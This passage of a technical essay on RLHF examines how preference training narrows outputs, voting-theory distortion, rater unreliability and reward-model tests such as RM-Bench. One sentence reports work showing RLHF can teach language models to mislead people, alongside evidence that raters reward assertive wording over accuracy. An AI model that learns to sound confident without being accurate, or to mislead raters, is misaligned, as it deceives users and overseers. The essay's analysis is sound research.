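| 0.01 | 58 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 571 | 3.9 | 29.5 |

On this reading, the measured bias has little effect on long answers at $\beta = 0.1$ but a strong effect on one-line jokes at low $\beta$. Even the corrected values are rough, because HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings may not share a scale with a particular reward model's scores, and because no single exponent reproduces a per-token bonus when answers differ in length.

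Two answers with equal correctness ratings can also differ in quality, because one is clear and the other rambles. Clear, well-organised text is probably easier for a base model to predict, so part of the 0.57 may reflect raters rewarding good writing. That part would belong in $r_{\text{true}}$, and the policy would narrow just as much, but towards better answers.

*Verbalized Sampling* presents typicality bias as a more fundamental cause of narrowing than the training algorithm, since the bias would persist even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. The formula only partly supports this claim. The bias enters through $\alpha/\beta$, so a small $\alpha$ has little effect unless $\beta$ is also small. The paper's remedy is to ask the model for several answers together with their probabilities, which changes the prompt but not $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

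### A small majority becomes near-certainty

Narrowing can happen even when raters don't prefer familiar text, as the near-tie between coffee and tea showed. If 60% of raters prefer coffee, the score gap is 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the 60–40 split becomes 98–2 in the policy. Here preference-based fine-tuning measures a small difference exactly and then amplifies it far too much, whereas critics usually complain that it misses small differences.

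Xiao and colleagues call the near-disappearance of an answer that many raters prefer preference collapse. Although they discuss the effect of a small $\beta$, their main concern is the reference model. At $\beta = 1$ and with an even-handed reference model, the policy matches the raters. If the reference model is lopsided, the policy inherits its bias, even against the majority. The table shows how often the policy would suggest coffee, which 60% of raters prefer:

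| Coffee's share in the reference model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% | practically 100% |

With a high $\beta$, answers that were typical before training stay typical. Lowering $\beta$ shifts probability toward the answer the majority prefers, until that answer has nearly all of it. No single value of $\beta$ gives 60% in all three rows.

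Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by sampling two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference model very often gave one of the two nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is the reason, because the probability of a text shrinks with every added token. If so, the finding is less alarming than it looks, because the probability of an exact sentence is a poor guide to how often a model expresses the view in it. For example, a long sentence recommending tea may be a thousand times less probable than a short one recommending coffee, even if the model recommends tea half the time across different wordings.

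### Matching the split instead of maximising

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that makes the policy's shares match the raters' preferences. They look for a function $R(\pi)$ such that maximising the average of $r + R(\pi)$ gives each answer the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

This extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two answers to any number. At a maximum, the objective's derivative with respect to each answer's probability must be the same, so $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ is constant across answers. Under the desired policy, $r$ equals $\log\pi$ plus a constant, so $R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ must equal $-\log\pi$ plus a constant. The solution is $R(\pi) = -\log\pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.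 The method therefore maximises reward plus entropy, with the entropy weighted by exactly one, and a 60–40 split among raters stays 60–40.

As written, this objective also removes the KL penalty, the only term that keeps the policy close to ordinary language. Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and a reward model that was not trained on them may not score them low enough. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method to OPT-1.3B, a small open model, its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, with high values usually indicating unnatural text) was 2,344, compared with 7 for ordinary RLHF. They therefore switched to a conditional version, which uses the entropy term for answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model and the KL penalty for the rest.

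The conditional version brought the policy closer to the reward model. At $\beta = 1$, the average divergence between the two models' preferences on pairs of answers fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. There is no amplification of majorities to correct at $\beta = 1$, so these gains must come from weakening the influence of the reference model. In the runs with $\beta = 0.1$, Xiao and colleagues divided the scores by $\beta$ before matching them, which would turn a 60–40 split into a target of 98–2. They argue that learned scores are often badly calibrated and that $\beta$ can correct the scale. But dividing by 0.1 makes the scores ten times as large, which helps only if they were too small and makes the calibration worse if they were right or too large.

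Closer matching did not make the output more varied, either. With the best-matching setting at $\beta = 1$, the Llama model's answers had lower measured entropy than under ordinary RLHF (0.79 compared with 1.05) and were more than twice as long.

Matching is also the wrong aim when one answer is correct. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for matching only on prompts whose answers depend on opinion or taste, so someone has to decide which prompts those are.

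### Near-duplicate answers

A policy that matches scores answer by answer gives a meaning more probability when more answers express it. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If people are as likely to prefer dogs as cats, the answers "dog" and "cat" get equal scores, and each should have a probability of one half. Adding "feline" with the same score gives each answer one third, so cats now have two thirds in total, although nobody's preferences have changed. The formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that a new option never changes the odds between two existing ones. This assumption is wrong for language because almost any answer can be paraphrased.

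In a larger version of the example, 60% of people prefer concise explanations and 40% prefer verbose ones, and nobody cares about differences within each kind. A matching policy that chooses between one concise text and one verbose text picks the concise one 60% of the time. With nine verbose texts, it picks the concise one 14% of the time, and with a hundred, 1.5%. Possible verbose texts usually outnumber concise ones. In simulations of an algorithm that tries to match human choice probabilities, Xu and colleagues found that the policy shifted toward verbose messages as the number of verbose messages grew. The entropy term of Xiao and colleagues is meant to produce the same kind of match, so it should have the same weakness wherever it applies.

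The KL penalty avoids this problem. If the reference model splits its 50% for cats equally between "cat" and "feline", each wording starts at 25%, and the total for cats stays at 50% when all responses score equally. Xiao and colleagues regard the reference model as a source of bias, but it also keeps paraphrases from counting as separate opinions.

Ordinary RLHF has a related problem when raters choose from more than two answers. Suppose they see nine concise explanations and one verbose one. The 60% who prefer brevity split their votes over nine texts, so each gets under 7%, while the verbose text gets the full 40% from everyone else. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the verbose text higher, and the policy learns the style that the minority prefers. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, standard RLHF always produced concise messages when each query showed two alternatives, and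 consistently produced verbose ones when it showed larger sets. They conclude that the usual method of comparing two answers and then maximising reward largely avoids this problem. That holds for their example, in which people are indifferent between texts of the same kind. With slightly more complex preferences, the result of training on pairwise comparisons also depends on which other answers are in the data.

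### One ranking for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority of 60% prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. If raters see every pair equally often and always choose according to their ranking, the answers win the following shares of their comparisons:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
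|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives B the highest score because of its loss function. Minimizing the loss makes the predicted number of wins for each answer equal the actual number. When all answers face the same mix of opponents, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by their total wins. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat their rivals. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore treat RLHF without a KL penalty as Borda voting.

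The best-fitting scores put B 0.31 above A and C 1.24 below A. These scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. Collecting more comparisons would not fix this, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. If the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy produces B about 21 times as often as A.

B is a sensible compromise because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. But B overtakes A only because it beats C, a weak answer, more often than A does, and this counts for less if C seldom appears in comparisons. In this example, B wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A wins if C makes up less. A reference model that often produces C, or many paraphrases of it, changes which of the two better answers the policy prefers.

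### How much satisfaction is lost on average

Votes also don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss with distortion, a quantity from voting theory. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. Distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A value of 1 is perfect, and 2 means users could have been twice as well off.

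In their model, each user chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry formula that multiplies utilities by a factor $k$. (They call it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL weight.) A user with the strongest possible preference votes for the favourite 73% of the time at $k = 1$ and 99.3% of the time at $k = 5$.

In the example of the user panicking about a presentation, suppose 80% of users slightly prefer the blunt reply, which gives them a utility of 0.1, against 0 for the warm one. The other 20% badly need the warm reply, which gives them a utility of 1, against 0 for the blunt one. The warm reply then has the higher average utility, 0.2 against 0.08. At $k = 1$ it also wins the vote, because the 80% choose almost at random and the blunt reply gets only 47%. At $k = 10$, the same people follow their slight preference more reliably, and the blunt reply wins with 58%. The best possible average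 utility is then 2.5 times that of a policy that always gives the blunt reply. More consistent raters make the result worse here because the majority's near-random choices were the only evidence that their preference was slight.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

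This bound is 1.08 at $k = 1$, 2.5 at $k = 5$ and 5 at $k = 10$. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. This method selects a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a head-to-head vote, and in the example with three answers it would choose A. Without a KL constraint, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is between about $k$ and the order of $k^2$. With the constraint, it grows exponentially in $k$, and no function of $k$ bounds it if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

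*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential growth in distortion to a mismatch between the distribution of answers in the comparison data and that of the reference model, a narrower cause than disagreement among users. In a variant of RLHF that clips (caps) the rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to $k$ if the two distributions match, which is the best possible up to a constant. If they differ, distortion in a representative case is of the order of $kB$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions.

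The two results are compatible because Gölz and colleagues look for the worst case, which involves a mismatch. How reassuring the newer bound is depends on $B$. Developers who sample both answers from the reference model, as in the basic recipe, meet the condition. Those who reuse a public dataset with answers from other models don't, and for long texts the mismatch can be large. If two models' log-probabilities for an answer differ by 0.1 per token, a 300-token answer has a log-ratio of 30. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, so it would help to measure the mismatch in the datasets developers use.

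### Groups with different tastes

A reward model can perform well on average but serve particular groups poorly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small simulation with 60 artificial raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical answers of 40 to 60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time and produced 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers fitted one simple reward model, a logistic regression on numerical summaries of the texts, to the choices of three quarters of the raters and tested it on the rest.

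The pooled model predicted 46.9% of the held-out choices, slightly worse than guessing. Its accuracy was 56.2% for one group and about 40% for each of the others. The researchers then sorted the raters into three clusters by the answers they preferred and fitted a separate reward model to each. Overall accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

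The simulation shows that one score cannot serve people who want opposite things, even if each group is fairly consistent. Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-served group the majority, but all three groups had the same number of raters, so the simulation doesn't show that majorities crowd out minorities. The test set had only about 240 comparisons. If these were spread evenly, each group's accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the gap between groups may be partly chance. The cluster models also had an advantage because they had some information about each rater's taste, and the researchers never trained a policy.

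Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a firmer basis for separate treatment. Their example has two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that doesn't depend on the user's type has an average utility of one half. Giving both answers equally often preserves the full range of answers, but each user still gets the wrong one half the time. A policy that uses the user's type can reach an average utility of 1.

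Their algorithm learns a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to, and groups may overlap. It needs one comparison per user. With enough data, it achieves the optimal bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once. The data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, though small groups require more. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL constraint allows, distortion for that group approaches 1.

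Brodkey and colleagues tested this method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing text. A second study used six answers to one question, but a language model generated the ratings. The method also requires developers to name the groups in advance and know which group each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the available information about users is unrelated to their tastes, no algorithm can guarantee better than the bound for the whole population.

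## Studies of human raters: which differences people notice and reward

The theory so far takes the raters' choices as given, but those choices may not reflect the fine differences between answers at all. An early OpenAI project ran into this problem.

### Raters who looked for copied sentences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For each kind of text, freelance raters made 60,000 judgments, each time picking the best of four summaries. The trained model copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit. Raters preferred its output to human-written summaries for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. However, they preferred a simple baseline, the first three sentences of the original text, to the model's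 output for 60% of the news articles and 55% of the posts.

Ziegler and colleagues told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Checking a summary for accuracy takes careful reading, whereas a rater can quickly see whether its sentences come from the article. The researchers concluded that some raters relied mainly on the quick check, though they don't report how many.

The shortcut often led raters to the right verdict. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 29 of the copying model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 20 and 11 for a version of the model that paraphrased more. So the raters did reward accuracy, but indirectly, by rewarding the copying that usually accompanies it. A rater who looks only for copied sentences can't give credit for a faithful paraphrase or tell a good selection of sentences from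 a poor one.

### Confident wording and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo measured which errors raters care about. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, by their own standards. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less.

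That could mean that raters don't mind factual errors or don't notice them. The crowdworkers who marked the errors agreed less about facts (0.64 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and unreliable marks make errors seem to lower ratings less than they do.

A second experiment tested whether raters notice errors. The researchers added hidden instructions that made the models write assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. They collected ratings of 1,500 texts and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. The cautious tone even led crowdworkers to report more factual errors in those texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were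 shorter and made fewer claims.

Complex language didn't mislead raters in this way. Their estimates of factual errors hardly changed with complexity, even though the researchers found fewer errors in the complex texts.

Overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Part of the correlation may arise because good answers can also sound more confident. The experts were researchers who had designed the experiment, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. Still, a policy trained on such ratings could learn to sound assertive without becoming more accurate. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues showing that RLHF can teach language models to mislead people.

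### How raters read two answers

Raters can also miss an error because they stop reading before they reach it. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 people to compare 1,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness, with three people judging each pair. The researchers blurred the text until the reader moved the mouse over it, so they could record which words each person read and for how long.

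Many raters decided before they finished reading the answers. The words they skipped were concentrated in the later parts, and they skipped more in the answer they rejected (21.7 words on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). They may have stopped because they had already seen enough, or they may have rejected an answer partly because they missed its ending. Either way, they had a fair chance of missing a mistake in the last sentence.

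Raters re-read a section in 54% of trials. They returned to the chosen answer more often (38%) than to the rejected one (25%), and 74% of those who re-read anything finished with the answer they chose. This looks more like confirming a decision than looking for a reason to change it. They did not re-read more often when the two answers were similar in meaning, although one would expect careful readers to do so. The similarity measure was rough, though, since two answers can mean nearly the same thing and still differ in quality.

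Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, and switching between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. The share of words read made no difference to agreement, which is only mildly reassuring because two raters who both skip the last sentence can easily agree. The mouse interface slowed people down, which may have encouraged skipping.

### How often raters agree

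Published agreement rates are well above chance but far from complete.

| Task | Who agrees with whom | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiest of four story continuations (Ziegler and colleagues) | Two raters | 38% | 25% |
| Same task | Two researchers | 62% | 25% |
| Best of four Reddit summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | Two raters | 46% | 25% |
| Same task | Two researchers | 61% | 25% |
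| Better of two answers, Anthropic data (de Langis and colleagues) | New raters and the original label | 59% | 50% |
| Better of two answers, Anthropic data (Wu) | New raters and the original label | 56% | 50% |

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters 63% of the time. In the mouse-tracking study, three people judged each pair, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If votes were evenly divided overall, two raters would have made the same choice about 63% of the time.

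Agreement between raters must fall as answers get closer in quality. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one answer, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this probability is 79% for a score gap of 2, 61% for a gap of 1 and 50.5% for a gap of 0.2. Ziegler and colleagues likewise report that their task lacked a clear right answer, especially when the outputs were similar, and such pairs played a large part in their training.

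An average agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across pairs. A rate of 63% can arise if raters split 75 to 25 on every pair, or if they are unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. In the second case, the labels on most pairs carry no information about which answer is better.

### Three causes of a near-even vote

Raters may split evenly between two outputs because they can't see the difference, see it but don't care, or disagree about which output is better. Someone who knows no physics can't see what is wrong with "entanglement" in the sentence about Schrödinger's cat. Most people would notice whether the cat is "sealed" or "shut" in its box but wouldn't prefer either word. People who read the blunt and the warm reply to a panicking user may disagree strongly about which is better.

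Better raters would help only with the first of these. Indifference needs no remedy, and firm disagreement calls for separate treatment of groups, as in the work of Brodkey and colleagues. Agreement rates can't tell the three apart, but other designs can:

| Cause | Same person judges the same pair again | Person must say which answer has the property | Person may answer "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
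| Can't see the difference | Repeats the choice about half the time | Guesses | Often does |
| Sees it, doesn't care | Repeats the choice about half the time | Answers correctly | Often does |
| Sees it, disagrees with others | Nearly always repeats the choice | Answers correctly | Rarely does |

These predictions hold only for minimal pairs. If one sentence about the cat is also longer, a rater who always prefers longer sentences will choose it every time, even without noticing the physics.

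Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that repeating 5% of the items to check raters' consistency adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also point out that this check can't detect when raters interpret the same word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both answer consistently, so their disagreement looks like a difference in values when they are answering different questions. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how groups respond to the same items.

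There is good evidence that some disagreement between raters is real rather than the result of guessing. *Diverging Preferences*, a study of human-labelled datasets, sorts the sources of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people on how harmful 150 prompts were. Raters' traits, such as education and experience of toxic content, explained part of the disagreement together with the content of the prompt, and tailoring predictions to individual raters made them significantly more accurate. If people had been guessing, their traits would not have helped predict their ratings. But the dataset deliberately focuses on contested prompts, so it doesn't show how common real disagreement is in ordinary comparisons.

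### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of chatbot answers rated on a 100-point scale, for people who had rated the same answer to the same prompt inconsistently. They found 44 cases in which a person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases there was nothing to have a preference about.

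Another 14 cases involved real considerations. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A repeat test would count this rater as unable to notice the difference or indifferent to it, although they may have seen both sides and weighed them differently each time.

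The 44 cases show what kinds of contradiction occur, but not how often. Among 683 pairs of ratings of closely matching items in PRISM, 20% differed by at least 15 points. The share is 55% in an appendix that uses a far larger pool of pairs. From the *PluriHarms* data, the researchers picked three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

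Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but details in their appendix suggest a lower figure. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared the majority verdicts. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. If all 150 prompts were included, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts. The 18.6% figure seems to come from adding the two counts. Dropping a random half of the raters would presumably flip some verdicts too, but the paper gives no such baseline.

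Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency also has a problem. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected for randomly chosen prompts. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 looks more consistent than one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions. Filtering out inconsistent raters may therefore remove some of those who draw the finest distinctions. It would also make the data stricter, since the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

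Wu tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from the Anthropic dataset and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer as their choice. Participants didn't object to 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

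The result suggests that many preferences between such answers are weak. It also means that the reasons raters write down afterwards are poor evidence of what they noticed. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the swap came after them. Participants saw only one answer at that point, and some who noticed the swap may have kept quiet.

Wu also found that randomly reversing 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of small reward models by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Reversing the labels on all the closest pairs resembles a bias shared by raters, such as trusting the more confident of two nearly equal answers, rather than random guessing.

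### What helps raters catch finer differences

People who share a detailed understanding of a task agree more. On a scale from 0% for chance to 100% for perfect agreement, two researchers in the data from Ziegler and colleagues scored 49% on story continuations, while two hired raters scored 17%. For Reddit summaries, the scores were 48% and 28%. Raters can agree and still be wrong, but Hosking and colleagues also found more factual errors than their crowdworkers did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of expertise, because the researchers also knew their project's aims and may have worked more slowly.

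Written criteria do not ensure accurate ratings. The crowdworkers who missed factual errors in assertive texts had a written definition of each error. In attention checks, they correctly marked texts that answered a different prompt as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge the facts independently of the prompt. Their bad overall impression of the texts had affected their judgment of the facts. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a trained, curated pool of raters. Ziegler and colleagues propose asking people to describe or correct a problem, since two raters who disagree about the worst flaw in a summary may still agree that both flaws are real.

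The evidence on reading time is only observational. In the mouse-tracking study, raters who disagreed had read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word versus 315), probably because hard pairs take longer. This doesn't show what would happen if raters had to spend more time on the same pair.

Graded judgments could in principle separate a slight preference from a strong one. Ziegler and colleagues first tried a scale from 1 to 10, but raters used it differently from one another and their standards drifted as the model changed. In tests on synthetic tasks, plain comparisons were almost as useful. The contradictory ratings in PRISM are another reason not to trust a single grade. An alternative is to repeat the comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues treat someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference worth training on.

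Raters' combined choices can also convey a fine difference that their individual choices convey poorly. For the story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 human choices and another on the scores of a program that recognises positive product reviews. Raters preferred the first model's continuations in 77% of cases, so the human choices contained information about happy stories that the program's scores lacked. Yet two raters picked the same continuation only 38% of the time. Raters also did fairly well on four pairs of *PluriHarms* prompts in which one version was somewhat worse, such as a more graphic description of children tormenting a cat. Only 8% of the judgments put the two versions clearly in the wrong order. In both tasks, any attentive reader can judge the difference from the text alone, without expert knowledge.

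## Tests of reward models on pairs that differ in one detail

In RLHF, the policy can learn a subtle distinction from raters' choices only if the reward model captures it. Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, measuring how often it scores the rater's choice higher. This agreement rate is hard to interpret for subtle distinctions. If raters split 60 to 40 on every pair, a reward model that always scores the majority's choice higher matches only 60% of the individual labels. A high rate may also reflect length or formatting more than accuracy.

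To make a minimal pair, a researcher changes one detail in an answer and has the reward model score both versions. The researcher knows which version is better without a vote, and any difference in score must come from that detail. The edits are artificial, though, so the test shows what a reward model can distinguish but not how often such pairs turn up in practice. Many benchmarks also contain pairs that differ in more than the intended detail, so it matters how the researchers built them.

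### Edited summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Ziegler and colleagues had found that their raters rewarded copied sentences, so Stiennon's team trained its raters more closely. These raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The team collected nearly 65,000 comparisons, mostly of summaries of Reddit posts, and fitted reward models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They then had people improve existing summaries with minimal edits. Other people compared the edited and original versions without knowing which was which.

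| Effect of the edit on length | 1.3B model prefers the edit | 6.7B model prefers the edit | People prefer the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

Overall, the larger model came within two percentage points of the human raters. That average understates the gap, because about three quarters of the edits lengthened the summary (a share calculated from the averages in the table). When the edit shortened the summary, the larger model was ten points behind people and the smaller one almost thirteen. With equal numbers of shortening and lengthening edits, the larger model would have preferred the edited summary 77.6% of the time, compared with 82.4% for people.

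Some of the edits changed a single word. One summary said that its writer didn't like a girl, and the correction said that he still liked her. The correction raised the score by 0.64, which under the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 65% of raters would prefer the corrected version. Stiennon and colleagues give seven such examples, and the score moved in the right direction in six. They chose the examples only from edits that changed the score by more than 0.5, so the examples show that a tiny edit can change a reward model's score a lot, but not how often this happens.

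The team also damaged good summaries in controlled ways. When they swapped who did what to whom, the smaller model preferred the original 93.1% of the time and the larger one 97.4%. The two versions are about the same length and share most of their words, so the models must have picked up something about meaning. The models were less reliable at judging sentence order. Given the first three sentences of a post both in their original order and shuffled, the smaller model preferred the original order 68.1% of the time and the larger one 75.5%.

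Another test used good summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The researchers added the line "What should I do?" to each summary. The smaller model scored the version with this pointless question higher about two thirds of the time, perhaps because many other Reddit posts end by asking for advice. The larger model made this mistake only a quarter of the time, but it was worse at rejecting a summary that consisted of the post's title printed twice. It scored the single title higher 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

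### Correct answers in a plain style against wrong ones in an elaborate style

The shortened summaries set a better text against a longer one by accident. In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues did this on purpose. For the chat questions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a correct answer. A prompt full of examples of corrupted sentences then got the same model to insert a factual error, and people checked both versions. GPT-4o also produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and bold type. Three versions of the correct answer against three versions of the wrong one make nine comparisons per question, which fall into three groups:

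- **easy**, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style
- **normal**, where the styles match
- **hard**, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style

The other parts of RM-Bench don't contain edited pairs. For maths and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. In one coding task, the function has to round 14.5 up to 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding, which gives 14, and includes a false claim that this meets the requirement. The differences in the safety pairs are important but not subtle, since each pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer from a different, uncensored model, or a helpful answer with a needless refusal.

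Even among the chat pairs, only those in the concise style are close to minimal, with correct and wrong answers both averaging 40 tokens. In the detailed plain style, the wrong answers average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so a reward model that favors longer answers is at a disadvantage in some of the normal comparisons too. The detailed answers about Schrödinger's cat also differ in more than "superposition" and "entanglement", because only the correct one gives the year of the thought experiment.

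Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The 46.6% that the paper highlights is the hard accuracy of the model with the best average. SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy, at 69.4%. It did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so it seems to favour plainer answers, the opposite of the usual bias. BTRM has the usual bias but almost the same average as SOLAR, so the average alone is little guide to how a model treats style.

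These numbers allow a rough test of gradient starvation, which predicts that most mistakes occur where a salient feature favours the worse answer. The Skywork model got 53.4% of the hard comparisons wrong, 25.3% of the normal ones and 11.0% of the easy ones. Elaborate style and correctness roughly cancelled out in the hard comparisons, so they had about the same effect on the model's scores. Style therefore explains a large part of the errors. But the model still got a quarter of the comparisons wrong when the styles matched, and leftover differences in length can explain only some of these. In the other cases, it probably failed to represent the error in the worse answer at all.

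Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, so an answer's length needn't affect its correctness score. Even so, the correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety pairs. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

RM-Bench also reports results for DPO models, which score an answer by its probability relative to the reference model. These models averaged between 57.5% and 62.1%, depending on the training data, while ordinary reward models trained on the same data averaged between 52.2% and 60.1%. When the researchers used the trained DPO model's probability alone, the range dropped to between 44.6% and 54.4%. Dividing by the reference probability removes much of the advantage that typical text has over unusual text, which may be why it helps so much here.

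### Scores since 2024

Newer reward models often write out an assessment before they name the better answer. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one of these generative reward models, STEP-GRM, on its intermediate judgments as well as its verdicts, and compared it with several others on RM-Bench.

| Model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average | Average without safety |
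|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.2% | 67.5% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 72.5% | 66.1% |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 86.4% | 65.5% | 91.3% | 74.4% | 68.7% |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 73.4% | 64.2% | 93.9% | 75.7% | 69.6% |

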